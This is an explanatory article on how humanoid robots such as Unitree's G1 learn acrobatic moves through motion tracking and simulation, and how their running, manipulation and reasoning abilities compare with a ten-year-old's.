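Engineers don't yet know how to make a robot tidy any room it enters, but they know how to teach one a backflip. The usual method is motion tracking, in which the robot practices in simulation until it can copy a recorded human movement without falling. Several research groups have published versions of this method since 2025 and tested them on the G1. Unitree has only outlined how it trained its robots for the gala, though it runs a joint laboratory with one of these groups.

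### From a person's movement to a robot's

The process starts with a recording of a person. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used LAFAN1, a public collection of motion-capture recordings that includes sprinting, turning jumps, crawling and dancing. Video is easier to get but less accurate. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), which works with AI-generated video, reports errors such as joints that bend too far, feet that slide and limbs that pass through the body.

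At least one robot at the gala learned from children. Noetix, whose humanoids acted in the comedy sketch, recorded the movements of children of different ages to train its small robot Xiaobumi, according to *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活* (Chen, Yang and Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

A G1 is shorter than an adult and has fewer joints, so it can't copy a person's joint angles directly. Engineers have to fit the movement to the robot's proportions, a step called retargeting. If the software matches only the geometry of each pose, the robot's feet slide across the floor when the person's feet stood still. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) removes the sliding by also modeling the contact between foot and floor. Training on the corrected movements cut the average global position error from 103 to 87 millimeters, although a second measure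 of position error stayed at about 30. *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) also filters and corrects the recordings so that the movements obey the laws of physics as far as possible.

### Practice in simulation

Engineers then train a policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next command. A motion-tracking policy typically receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, the rotation of its body, its own previous command, and the pose that the recording calls for at that moment. It improves through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behavior that earns more reward becomes more likely. The closer the robot stays to the recording, the more reward it earns. *UniLab* (2026), a training system whose exercises for the G1 include flips and wall climbing, gives each part of the tracking reward the same form:

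reward = exp(−error² ÷ σ²)

The error is the gap between what the robot is doing and what the recording shows, such as the distance between its hand and where the hand should be. The exponential function (exp) turns that gap into a number between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) sets how much error is tolerable. If σ is 10 centimeters, a hand in exactly the right place scores 1, a hand 5 centimeters off scores 0.78, one 10 centimeters off scores 0.37, and one 20 centimeters off scores 0.02.

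Liao and colleagues add up four such terms, for the position, orientation, speed and rotation speed of selected body parts. They subtract penalties for joints close to their limits, jerky commands and collisions between parts of the robot's own body.

If σ is too small, the robot gets no useful signal that it is improving. For example, if σ is 10 centimeters and a beginner's hand is 40 centimeters off, improving to 30 centimeters barely raises its score. A much larger σ would solve that problem but would give sloppy copies nearly full marks. Xie and colleagues therefore adjust σ during training to match the robot's current error. The moves they ran on a real G1 include a roundhouse kick, a 360-degree spin and tai chi, according to the *KungfuBot* project page.

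Where each practice attempt begins in the recording also matters. Liao and colleagues end an attempt when the robot falls or strays too far, and start more attempts from the passages where it keeps failing. The robot learned a long dance that includes a cartwheel in 8,000 rounds of training with this method, but was still failing at the cartwheel after 30,000 rounds without it.

The same method can backfire on harder acrobatics. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) found that the method kept restarting one movement from midair poses the robot could not yet handle, so the attempts stayed short. On another movement, a 360-degree side flip, the BeyondMimic approach got stuck at a reward of 7.8. A three-stage curriculum that teaches the rough shape of a movement before training for precision reached 54.6.

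### From the simulator to the real robot

A simulator never matches the real world exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, the battery may sit slightly off center, and commands may take a few milliseconds longer to reach the motors. Engineers prepare the policy for these differences by randomly varying the simulated conditions, a technique called domain randomization.

*OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the coefficient of static friction from 0.3 (slippery) to 1.6 (very grippy). It also shifted the robot's center of mass by up to five centimeters, delayed its commands by up to 15 milliseconds, and pushed it every one to three seconds. Wang Xingxing is one of the paper's ten authors, but the first author is Yunshen Wang.

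Training a policy on too much variation may make it move cautiously or jitter. Liao and colleagues vary only the floor's friction, the calibration of the joints and the torso's center of mass. They also add random disturbances.

On the real robot, the policy sends each joint a target angle, and a simple controller converts it into torque, or turning force:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

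Kp is the stiffness. Like a spring, it pulls harder the further the joint is from its target. Kd is the damping, which resists motion and keeps the joint from overshooting. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* uses a Kp of 300 and a Kd of 6 for the G1's knee. A knee that is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target and turning toward it at one radian per second therefore gets a torque of 300 × 0.1 − 6 × 1, or 24 newton-meters. No G1 joint can produce more than 120 newton-meters, according to the robot's Unitree (2025) brochure. In the paper's setup, the policy sets new targets 50 times a second and the controller updates the torque 500 times a second.

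Liao and colleagues keep the joints' stiffness low, because stiff joints amplify sensor errors and absorb landings badly. Their policy therefore learns to set target angles beyond the intended pose to get the torque it needs, much as a person has to pull a soft spring further than a stiff one to get the same force.

### Twenty-four hard moves on a real G1

A policy trained on a single movement can become very precise, but one trained on many at once tends to move cautiously and fail at the hardest ones. Yunshen Wang and colleagues wanted to train one policy that could do flips, handsprings, breakdancing and martial arts. They trained a specialist policy for each movement, then trained a larger network to reproduce all the specialists' commands. Finally, they froze that network and trained a small second one to correct its commands, in a simulation where the motors weaken at high speed, as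 real ones do.

In simulation, the finished policy succeeded in 95.6% of attempts at a set of about 60 extreme movements. A policy that learned all the movements together from scratch succeeded in 79.5%, and a simpler network that copied the specialists succeeded in 89.2%. The gaps were smaller on movements that none of the policies had practiced, where the finished policy succeeded in 89.5% of attempts, compared with 85.3% for the policy trained from scratch and 86.0% for the simpler network.

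The researchers then tested 24 of the extreme movements on a real G1 in 157 attempts. They counted an attempt as a success if the robot finished without human intervention or a safety shutdown. The robot succeeded 143 times, or 91%. It landed 53 of 55 flips and completed 28 of 30 martial arts attempts, but only 12 of 15 in the category the researchers call acrobatics.

Some of the trouble came from the knee motors, which can brake so sharply on a hard landing that they trip the robot's electrical protection. Acrobatic moves became reliable only after the researchers penalized this kind of braking during training.

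These are strong results for such difficult moves, though the robot had practiced all 24 in simulation and the criterion doesn't measure how good the moves looked. A live broadcast needs a higher success rate. If 24 robots each tried one such move with a 91% chance of success, and their failures were independent, all of them would succeed only about one time in nine. Unitree presumably reached much higher reliability by rehearsing one routine on one stage. Liu Shaoshan, who heads an embodied AI center in Shenzhen, told Chen and colleagues that repeated tuning can raise a show's success rate.

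### What Unitree has confirmed

Several of these steps match what Unitree has said about the gala. A Unitree technician told Chen and colleagues that the team built physical models of the weapons and used large-scale reinforcement learning in simulation to teach the robots to handle them. According to the press release, the team started from general control models it had already trained and fine-tuned them for the show. For the flip from the launching platform, Unitree ran hundreds of millions of training iterations in simulation before making adjustments on real robots, as Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* (2026) also reported.

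That number is hard to interpret because "iteration" could mean several things. In research papers it usually means one update of the policy after a batch of practice, and Liao and colleagues needed about 10,000 updates for a long routine. Unitree was more likely counting single commands or whole attempts. At 50 commands a second, 300 million commands would take about 69 days of practice, while 300 million attempts of three seconds each would take about 28 years. Either is practical in simulation, where many robots can practice at once. *UniAct* (2025) trains 16,384 simulated robots in parallel, so each would need six minutes of practice to reach the total for commands, or 15 hours to reach the total for attempts.

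Unitree has not said where the gala movements came from, what reward it used, or which conditions it varied. We can reasonably infer that the robots copied recordings of people, because imitation and reinforcement learning drive the G1 according to its brochure, Unitree retargeted the LAFAN1 recordings that other researchers use, and Wang Xingxing co-authored *OmniXtreme* in the month of the gala. The reward formula and the ranges of friction and delay are more speculative, since they come entirely from published research.

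### What "fully autonomous" meant

Unitree called its act the world's first "fully autonomous" martial arts performance by a group of humanoids. The claim is about how the robots carried out the routine, which they had no part in choosing.

Each robot had to keep its balance and its place in the formation. To hold its position, it used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and sensors in its own body. Unitree says the software processed information about the surroundings hundreds of times a second and could track the robot's position even during a flip, when older methods tend to lose it.

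People chose the moves, their order and their timing beforehand. According to Geopolitechs, Unitree's Lian Yingying told CCTV that the team sometimes adjusted a movement by a tenth of a second to fit the music and the human performers. A central system coordinated the group during the show. The robots had about as much freedom as dancers in a chorus line, who keep their own balance and spacing but don't choose the steps.

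Geopolitechs suggested, without offering evidence, that the robots might have been remotely controlled. An operator with a joystick couldn't have balanced them, because people take about a fifth of a second to react and a typical policy issues ten commands in that time. But a performer could have supplied the movements live. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) describes a G1 copying flips and spinning kicks from a person in a motion-capture suit, although the robot's own policy still keeps it upright. The only evidence that nobody steered the robots during the gala is Unitree's own statement, but its account is technically plausible. *OmniXtreme*'s policy, for example, runs entirely on the G1's onboard computer.

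### Robots against ten-year-olds

In China's national fitness standard for schools, fourth-grade boys, who are mostly nine or ten, get full marks for running 50 meters in 8.7 seconds and pass with 11.1. In a 1985 survey used by the President's Challenge, a former American school program, the median ten-year-old boy ran a mile in 9 minutes 48 seconds and the median girl in 11 minutes 22 seconds. At the same pace, 1,500 meters would take boys about nine minutes and girls about ten and a half. Children of this age can typically jump about 25 to 30 centimeters straight up. The Movement ABC, a common test of children's coordination, times seven- to ten-year-olds standing on one leg on a balance board for up to 30 seconds.

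The fastest robot times come from the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reported that a robot ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds at the opening ceremony, beating Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, then won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). Wang had predicted in March that a robot would run the distance in under ten seconds, and a competitor's robot did so about five months later.

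Days before the games, Unitree released a video of a new model nicknamed "Superman". TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) notes that the company gave no detailed test protocol covering the surface, the load or whether the robot could repeat the results.

| Measure | Typical ten-year-old | Robot | Which robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sprint speed | 4.5 to 5.7 m/s over 50 m (boys, from a pass to full marks) | 11.6 m/s over 100 m | Tiangong Ultra, race result |
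| Top speed | Schools rarely measure it | 12.66 m/s | Unitree's Superman, **company figure** |
| 1,500 m | About 9 minutes (boys) or 10½ (girls) | Just over 6 minutes | A Unitree robot, **company figure** |
| Standing jump | Body rises about 25 to 30 cm | 2 m | Unitree's Superman, **company figure** |
| Balance on one leg | Test stops at 30 seconds | Completed one-legged poses, no time published | G1, laboratory test |

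Wang quoted the 1,500-meter time in March and said it beat everyone on his staff, according to Asia Business Daily. It would also beat the median 17-year-old boy in the American survey, who would need about six and a half minutes. Other robots are probably much faster by now. In April, a humanoid made by the phone company Honor finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, an average of about 3 minutes 35 seconds per 1,500 meters.

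The jumps in the table are not directly comparable. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* puts the human record about 30 centimeters below the robot's two meters. A record of about 1.7 meters fits jumping onto a platform with the legs tucked up. A ten-year-old would score higher on that test than on a plain vertical jump, but still far below the robot.

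Balance is the weakest comparison, because nobody seems to have given a humanoid the children's test. Liao and colleagues had a G1 stand on one leg and hold a pose with its body tipped forward. It completed both, though it occasionally wobbled and had to correct itself.

Different robots hold these records, while a single ten-year-old can do everything in the table, though less impressively. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 meters, and it won the 400 meters in 38.15 seconds. Honor's robot set the half-marathon time, Superman set the jump record, and the G1 performed the kung fu.

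Ordinary models are also much slower than the record holders. The G1's brochure gives its speed as 2 meters per second. A brochure from Unitree (2026) lists 3.3 meters per second for the larger H1, with a potential above 5, and less than 2 for the H1-2. A fourth-grade boy in China who ran at 4 meters per second, the speed the robots reached at the gala, would not pass the 50-meter test. Depending on the model, a humanoid may run more slowly than a ten-year-old or faster than any human ever has. The fastest robots have no age-equivalent score, since no one of any age runs 100 meters in 8.64 seconds.

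If Wang had meant movement, as BB.LV's account could suggest, "ten" would have been a poor choice of age, because it is far too low for backflips and may be too high for getting around in everyday surroundings.

### Soft ground, shoves and new games

A sprint takes place on a flat, familiar track, and the robot only has to run straight ahead. But even stopping can be difficult. The robot lost its balance and crashed hard right after its 9.39-second run, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

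Unfamiliar ground is harder for the robots. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes a G1 on a soft mattress, a surface that was not part of its training. The robot could squat and move its arms with both feet planted, but the researchers concluded that it would need dedicated training to walk there steadily. Most ten-year-olds can walk across a mattress. The training in *OmniXtreme* did include uneven ground, but with steps no more than a centimeter high.

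Robots cope better with shoves. In the mattress study, researchers also pushed and dragged the G1 on ordinary ground while it replayed movements, and it kept or regained its balance in every case they describe. *Stubborn* (2026) tests whether a G1 can resume its routine after a disturbance strong enough to knock it over. At the gala, by contrast, the contact with the young martial artists was choreographed.

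Robots can still have trouble with contact that their training did not cover. Liao and colleagues saw occasional failures when a robot was getting up, because its estimate of its own position depends on assumptions about which body parts touch the ground. They also note that policies trained by reinforcement learning often behave erratically once a robot has fallen or something is blocking its way. A child who trips over a playmate usually gets up and carries on.

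The largest difference may be in how robots and children learn something new. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) comes closest to the way a child learns by watching, but the result is only one skill. It trains a simulated G1 from a single video of a person failing at a task, such as walking along a log or kicking a football into a goal. The system tries several possible rewards for 300 rounds of training each, then trains the most successful version for another 1,500.

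A ten-year-old who joins an unfamiliar ball game has to kick the ball, understand the rules from a hurried explanation, work out who is on which side, and adjust when the others start to cheat, all on whatever grass is there. Most children manage this in an afternoon. The motion-tracking systems that produced the kung fu don't do this, because a person or another program has to supply the movement.

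## Handling objects in unfamiliar places

The kung fu robots always had a movement to copy, but a robot folding a shirt does not, because the right movement depends on how the shirt is lying.

### Why a shirt is harder than a backflip

Motion tracking works because engineers can grade a robot at every instant of a backflip by comparing its pose with the recording. This comparison is less useful for folding a shirt, because the robot could match a recording almost exactly and still leave a sleeve hanging out, or fold the shirt neatly with movements that nobody recorded. Engineers can instead reward the robot for the finished result, but an untrained robot moving at random almost never folds a shirt, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from.

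Objects also vary far more than floors. A kitchen holds mugs with and without handles, bags that change shape when someone lifts them, and glasses that a camera can barely detect. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, contrasts structured factories with homes, where a robot must handle a vast range of unfamiliar objects.

Handling objects also depends on touch. In a solo backflip, the robot touches only the ground, which doesn't move. When a hand closes on an egg, the egg can roll, slip or break, and the best warning comes from the pressure on the fingertips. The camera is least useful at that moment because the hand blocks its view. Similarly, watching does little to help a person button a coat with numb fingers.

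Assembly leaves the least room for error. A robot can place a cup three centimeters from its intended spot without causing a problem, but a plug that is three millimeters off won't go into the socket.

### From camera image to movement

Many current attempts at general-purpose handling use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures with words, then train it on recordings of people doing tasks by remote control. For *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), operators with virtual-reality headsets and hand controllers steered a simulated Unitree G1 through household tasks for 51.5 hours.

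If someone asks the trained robot to put the blue cup on the shelf, it repeats the same loop many times, and errors can occur at each stage.

1. The robot takes a picture and reads the angles of its joints. If glare or the robot's own hand hides part of the cup, the estimate of the cup's position may already be a centimeter off.
2. The model connects the instruction with the picture. If there is also a blue bowl on the table, it may pick out the wrong object.
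3. The model outputs a short sequence of movements, which researchers call an action chunk. The chunk resembles what the operators did in similar situations, so it may suit the cups in the training data better than this one.
4. A controller turns the chunk into motor commands. The arm sags a little under the weight, or the fingers slide, and the hand ends up slightly away from its target.
5. The robot takes a new picture and the loop starts again.

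The length of a chunk determines how long the robot acts on old information. In the real-robot tests of *RARA* (2026), the model predicts 16 steps, and the robot executes the first eight before the model predicts again. *Entangle* (2026) uses 24-step chunks, which last 2.4 seconds at ten steps per second, and the robot executes between six and all 24 steps. If it executes all 24 and the cup slips after half a second, the hand keeps moving for nearly two seconds as if it still held the cup. Shorter chunks reduce the delay but require more computing, and successive predictions may not match, which makes the movement jerky.

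Errors also compound. A hand that has drifted a centimeter to the left produces a camera image slightly different from those in the training data, so the next prediction is a little worse and the hand drifts further. Skilled operators seldom get into such positions, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these models have the most difficulty combining scenes, objects and actions in ways that did not occur in training. A robot that has practiced opening drawers in one kitchen and lifting pans in another may still fail to take a pan out of a drawer in a third. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a test of generalization, attributes such failures partly to the shortage of robot data. A robot might therefore recognize a garlic press from pictures but be unable to squeeze it.

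### Wang on the last few centimeters

In his August speech at the World Robot Conference, Wang also explained why success rates fall so far from nearly 100% when the object or surroundings change. According to an edited transcript, *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (Chen Yuelin, 2026), he said that today's models get the general movement roughly right, but the robot cannot correct a small remaining error in the last few centimeters, or even millimeters, when it seems about to grasp the object. The Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman* adds that, in Wang's account, the robot cannot process the touch feedback it needs at that moment.

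Wang contrasted robots with language models, whose inputs and outputs are digital. A model that outputs the word "cup" outputs exactly that word, while a robot hand commanded to move ten centimeters may move 9.8. Wang said that such deviations build up with every round of sensing and acting (高, 2026, *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*).

Physical imprecision can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same arm with the same motors succeeds almost every time in the familiar room. Training there must have taught the model the final corrections for those particular objects, and a new object needs different ones. Many of the failures caused by poor generalization happen in the last centimeter, because a roughly correct movement is good enough until then.

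As a result, engineers have to retrain the robot for each new task. Wang gave this as a reason Unitree had not promoted its robots for factory work on a large scale. He also said the robots could do some simple assembly, but less efficiently than people.

At the same conference, Gao Jiyang, the founder of the robotics company Galaxea, gave figures for these problems, as 吴 and colleagues reported. He said that teaching a model one long task takes about ten hours of additional training, which he hoped the industry would cut to one hour in 2027. He also said that robots work at 70 to 80% of human efficiency and are reliably precise to within a centimeter, but not yet to within a millimeter. He thought dozens of robots practicing together through reinforcement learning could reach millimeter precision and raise success on a task to 99.9%. Someone would still have to arrange that practice, and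 it would solve the precision problem for the practiced task.

Wang gave the example of a robot that tidies a meeting room. People can mess up the room however they like, and the robot puts it back in order, using a single model that switches between seven or eight tasks. The robot works slowly. Unitree collected the data and trained the model mainly in one meeting room, so the demonstration is good evidence that the robot can handle different messes, but its performance in other rooms would need to be tested separately.

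Wang had just taken his company public, so he had little to gain by exaggerating its products' weaknesses, though he presented them as weaknesses of the whole industry.

### Twenty steps at 95 percent

Household jobs are long, and a robot that is good at each step can still be poor at the whole job. If each step succeeds with probability p, and if errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a job of n steps succeeds with probability

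p × p × … × p = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 95% of individual steps would finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Clearing a table for four can easily take 20 steps, since each plate requires at least one grasp and one placement. Wang has set the threshold for a breakthrough at 80% of tasks, and to finish 80% of these 20-step jobs, the robot would need to succeed at about 98.9% of steps.

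A robot that notices its errors does much better. Suppose it notices a fraction d of its failures and gets one more try at each, with the same chance of success as before. The success rate for a step becomes

p + (1 − p) × d × p

| Share of failures the robot notices | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 86% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

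Getting from 36% to 86% requires no improvement in the robot's first attempt, so noticing failure may help as much as better hands. But trying again won't help if the failure can't be undone, as with a dropped egg, or if its cause remains, as with a jar too wide for the robot's hand.

Shared causes of failure can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. If a robot failed at every step in five kitchens out of a hundred and succeeded at every step in the other 95, its average success rate would be 95% both per step and for the whole job. Real robots probably fall somewhere between this case and the simple calculation, with failures that cluster around certain objects and rooms.

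Developers have started to use a separate model to detect failed steps. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model moves the robot while another, Gemini Robotics ER 2, tracks the task and helps the robot correct itself if a step fails. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That is fast enough to notice a cup on the floor but too slow to tighten a grip while the cup is slipping, which is the kind of correction Wang said was missing.

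The tests in *X2Real* (2026) are consistent with Wang's account. All four general-purpose models tested did worse on simulated tasks when conditions differed from those in training. They often completed part of a task such as plugging in a charger or driving a screw, but almost never finished it.

### How far success falls on new tasks

*LocoManiLab* is the most relevant test for Unitree because it uses the G1. Dewei Wang and colleagues built simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms and offices with 234 tasks, each a single action or a chain of two to four. They trained 12 policies on lists of 50 tasks, then tested the policies on those tasks, on new tasks in the same rooms, and on new tasks in rooms not in the training data.

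The policy that did best on new tasks succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 25.2% of attempts at new tasks in familiar rooms. No policy succeeded in more than 15.5% of attempts at new tasks in new rooms. Three of the policies also ran on a real G1 in three matching tasks and ranked in a similar order, which gives some support to the simulation results.

Wang Xingxing is one of the paper's authors, so the paper is not independent support for his view. It also changes the task each time, while he was talking about the same task with a different object or in a different place. That is a milder change, so success might fall less. The training set was also small, and starting positions in the demonstrations varied by no more than five centimeters for the robot and two for the objects, so the policies had seen little variety even in the tasks they knew.

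*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) finds a similar pattern in tests of π0.5, a model made by Physical Intelligence rather than Unitree. Across five simulated runs with different random seeds, π0.5 averaged 59% on tasks it had trained on and 24% on tasks it had not. The model completed some of the new tasks at least once, such as closing a microwave and turning off a light, but failed at others, such as turning on an oven and closing a laptop.

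On the familiar tasks in that study, the model closed a jar in 87% of attempts and opened a drawer in 82%, but it never got a ring onto a square peg. Its average was 59%, far below Wang's "close to 100%". His figure describes models with plenty of data and special training for one setting. The breadth of general-purpose models makes them less reliable, even on tasks they have practiced.

*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) comes closer to the change Wang described, since it keeps the task the same and rearranges the objects. It reports how control programs did, before and after a round of improvement, on layouts the developers had held back. All the results are from simulation.

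| Task on layouts held back for testing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
| Fold clothes | 41% | 59% |
| Make toast | 29% | 29% |
| Plug in a charger | 11% | 23% |
| Insert a key | 0% | 18% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

The improvement was very large for bowls and screws but modest for keys and chargers. Screws also require precision, so the need for precision doesn't fully explain the difference. The table has no matching results for familiar layouts, so it doesn't show how far success fell, but it does show that the skills are uneven when the objects' positions change.

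Robots can have trouble with objects that most people would consider familiar. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained a policy to open doors in simulation and then tested it on three real doors. The policy was less reliable at grasping the handles of two of them. Both had the handle on the right, which was rare in the training data, and the researchers suggest this as a possible cause.

The best evidence against a steep fall comes from a more recent paper, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which presents AMP1, an AI agent that controls robots without demonstrations, training or practice runs. AMP1 succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, positions and instructions of older tasks to catch models that have memorized them. It succeeded in 96.0% of attempts on two simulated household tasks that require the robot to move around. Because AMP1 had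 no training setting to leave, the fall Wang described doesn't apply to it in the usual way.

These results are strong evidence that at least some current systems can handle unfamiliar tasks. The evidence is weaker for the last few millimeters of a movement, because simulators simplify friction and contact. Two household tasks are also a small sample of the tasks in a home.

More training data also helps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real movement recordings, roughly 2,000 times as much as the simulated recordings in *LocoManiLab*. The model averaged 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, beating the previous best by 10.8 percentage points. The gain was largest on combinations of tasks missing from its training. If that trend holds, the G1's low figures partly reflect how little data its policies had.

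Wang was right that robots do worse in unfamiliar situations. The learned models in these tests succeeded less than half as often on new tasks as on familiar ones. But he was probably too sweeping in applying this to the whole field, at least by November.

### The brackets at Mercedes-Benz

On November 10, Google DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action model, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, used the model to sort car parts at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, with a 96% success rate.

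Song Ziqiao (2026) reported in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put each in the right container. Loose brackets lie at all angles and overlap, so the robot could not repeat one movement. The rest of the task varied much less, because the robot had one job with known parts, bins and containers, and it was not asked to fetch other objects from another room.

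Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few more weeks of training had markedly improved the robot's performance, which fell only slightly when it moved to the real production lines. The small drop is encouraging, since Wang's warnings included changes of surroundings. But the robot was still doing the same task, and weeks of preparation for one task is close to what Wang meant by a fixed, well-trained setting.

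Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. If the robot had succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. If the 96% refers to single brackets rather than complete sets, and the robot's errors are independent, a set of ten would be correct only about two-thirds of the time.

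The November result is much better than the figures DeepMind gave in July for the previous model, but the July tasks were more varied and too different for a direct comparison. According to the July figures in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Apollo successfully picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With a more dexterous hand, it tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts and closed a ziplock bag in 40%.

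The same hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The two tasks use nearly the same turning movement in opposite directions. But to screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line up the thread with the socket, whereas an installed bulb is already aligned. The difference clearly illustrates Wang's point about the last few millimeters.

DeepMind has since tested the new model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success on some tasks rose by as much as 100%, which presumably means it doubled. The July percentages are therefore probably too low for some of these tasks today.

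### Hands at three, five and ten

The milestone checklists of the CDC, the American public health agency, list skills that at least three-quarters of children have by a given age. By three, these include putting on loose pants or a jacket, using a fork and stringing large beads. By five, they include fastening some buttons and doing simple chores such as matching socks or clearing the table. Children usually learn to tie laces at around six, the age Brooks chose for his dexterity goal.

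A typical ten-year-old does all of these without much thought, and folding a T-shirt is easy at that age. In a friend's kitchen, a three-year-old can carry a spoon to the table if someone hands it over, and a five-year-old can clear the plates. A ten-year-old can find the glasses by opening cupboards, butter some bread with an unfamiliar knife and wipe up afterward, without separate training for each task.

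Nobody appears to have tested children and robots on the same set of these jobs, so any age equivalent is a rough judgment. *ScaleEvals* (November 2026) tested five general-purpose models on 20 ordinary tabletop tasks and scored how far each model got, from 0 to 1. All five put a banana on a blue plate without difficulty. Their scores for putting bread into a toaster ranged from 0 to 0.75, and none scored above 0.25 for assembling a pyramid. The models' averages over all 20 tasks ranged from 0.26 to 0.54. With only two attempts per task, the individual scores are noisy, but the gap between the banana and pyramid tasks is too wide to be chance.

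No single age describes a robot's ability at practiced tasks. A robot that ties bows and uses a pipette does both better than most five-year-olds, and the one at Mercedes-Benz might sort brackets for longer than any ten-year-old would. Such a robot can still fail at something a toddler finds easy.

For handling ordinary objects in unfamiliar places, the closest age is about three, though most of the robots in these tests perform below that level. A three-year-old would also struggle to handle a trash bag or a light bulb, or to insert a charger. But a healthy three-year-old can pick almost any small, light thing off the floor in almost any house, and will grab again if the first attempt misses. In July, Apollo picked things up from the floor in fewer than half of its attempts.

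Humanoid robots are far below a ten-year-old's level at handling objects in unfamiliar places. The gap is widest in a strange kitchen, where the child may never have seen the bread knife, the cupboards or the way the family stacks its plates. In the nearest robot test, a simulated G1 attempted new tasks in new rooms, with a success rate of at most 15.5%. AMP1's results are the main reason to expect that age three will soon be too low an estimate, provided that the agent can do with real cloth, handles and plugs what it has done in simulation.

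## Language, knowledge and planning: testing the cognitive reading

Finding the glasses in a strange kitchen takes thought as well as physical skill. The child has to guess where people usually keep glasses, remember which cupboards she has already opened, and stop looking if someone hands her a mug. Dong-A Ilbo took Wang to be rating abilities of this kind. Whether the comparison is accurate in that sense depends heavily on which software the robot is running.

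### The gala software and a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text and, nowadays, pictures. It can answer questions, write computer programs and draw up plans. Engineers connect one to a robot by sending the model camera images and a list of commands the robot accepts. This system has little in common with the software behind the robots' kung fu.

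| | Gala routine | G1 with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives | Joint angles, the body's rotation, its position on the stage | Camera images, joint positions, instructions in ordinary language |
| Remembers | The routine and how far along it is | General knowledge from training, the session so far, any notes it has saved |
| Decides | The next target for each joint, typically 50 times a second | What to do next and in what order, often after many seconds |

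The two kinds of software often work together. The language model outputs a step, such as walking to the table, and a movement policy keeps the robot upright on the way. *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？* (胡, 2026) reports Wang's view that AI for movement needs only modest computing power and can run on the robot, while decision-making still relies on distant data centers (the cloud).

Language models do much worse without this help. In *Frontier Red Team*, the American AI company Anthropic describes experiments in which models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large evaluation of a newer OpenAI model, found a similar weakness. On one set of simulated handling tasks, the model succeeded in 15.6% of attempts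 when it specified where the hand should go, and in 9.7% when it specified joint angles.

Nobody could give the gala policy an intelligence test, because it cannot take questions as input. The cognitive reading could be true only if the robot is connected to a language model.

### How ten-year-olds think

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose account of children's thinking dominated the field for decades, placed children of about seven to eleven in the concrete operational stage, when they reason logically about things they can see, handle or picture. If someone pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, a five-year-old will often say that there is now more water. A ten-year-old knows that the amount is the same and can explain why, for instance by saying that nobody added any. In Piaget's scheme, children start to reason systematically about abstractions and hypothetical cases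 at about eleven or twelve. A ten-year-old who wants to know what makes a pendulum swing faster may change the weight and the string's length together, and then can't tell which one mattered.

Later psychologists kept many of Piaget's observations but rejected the idea that a child's whole mind moves through the stages in step. Children often succeed years earlier than he thought if the task makes sense to them. In the 1970s James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson showed children aged four to six two equal rows of counters, one of which was then disarranged. The children were much more likely to say that the rows still had the same number when a "naughty" teddy bear moved the counters than when an adult moved them on purpose. What a ten-year-old can do also depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. Michelene Chi reported in 1978 that skilled chess players of about ten remembered positions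 on the board better than less skilled adults, although the adults remembered more digits.

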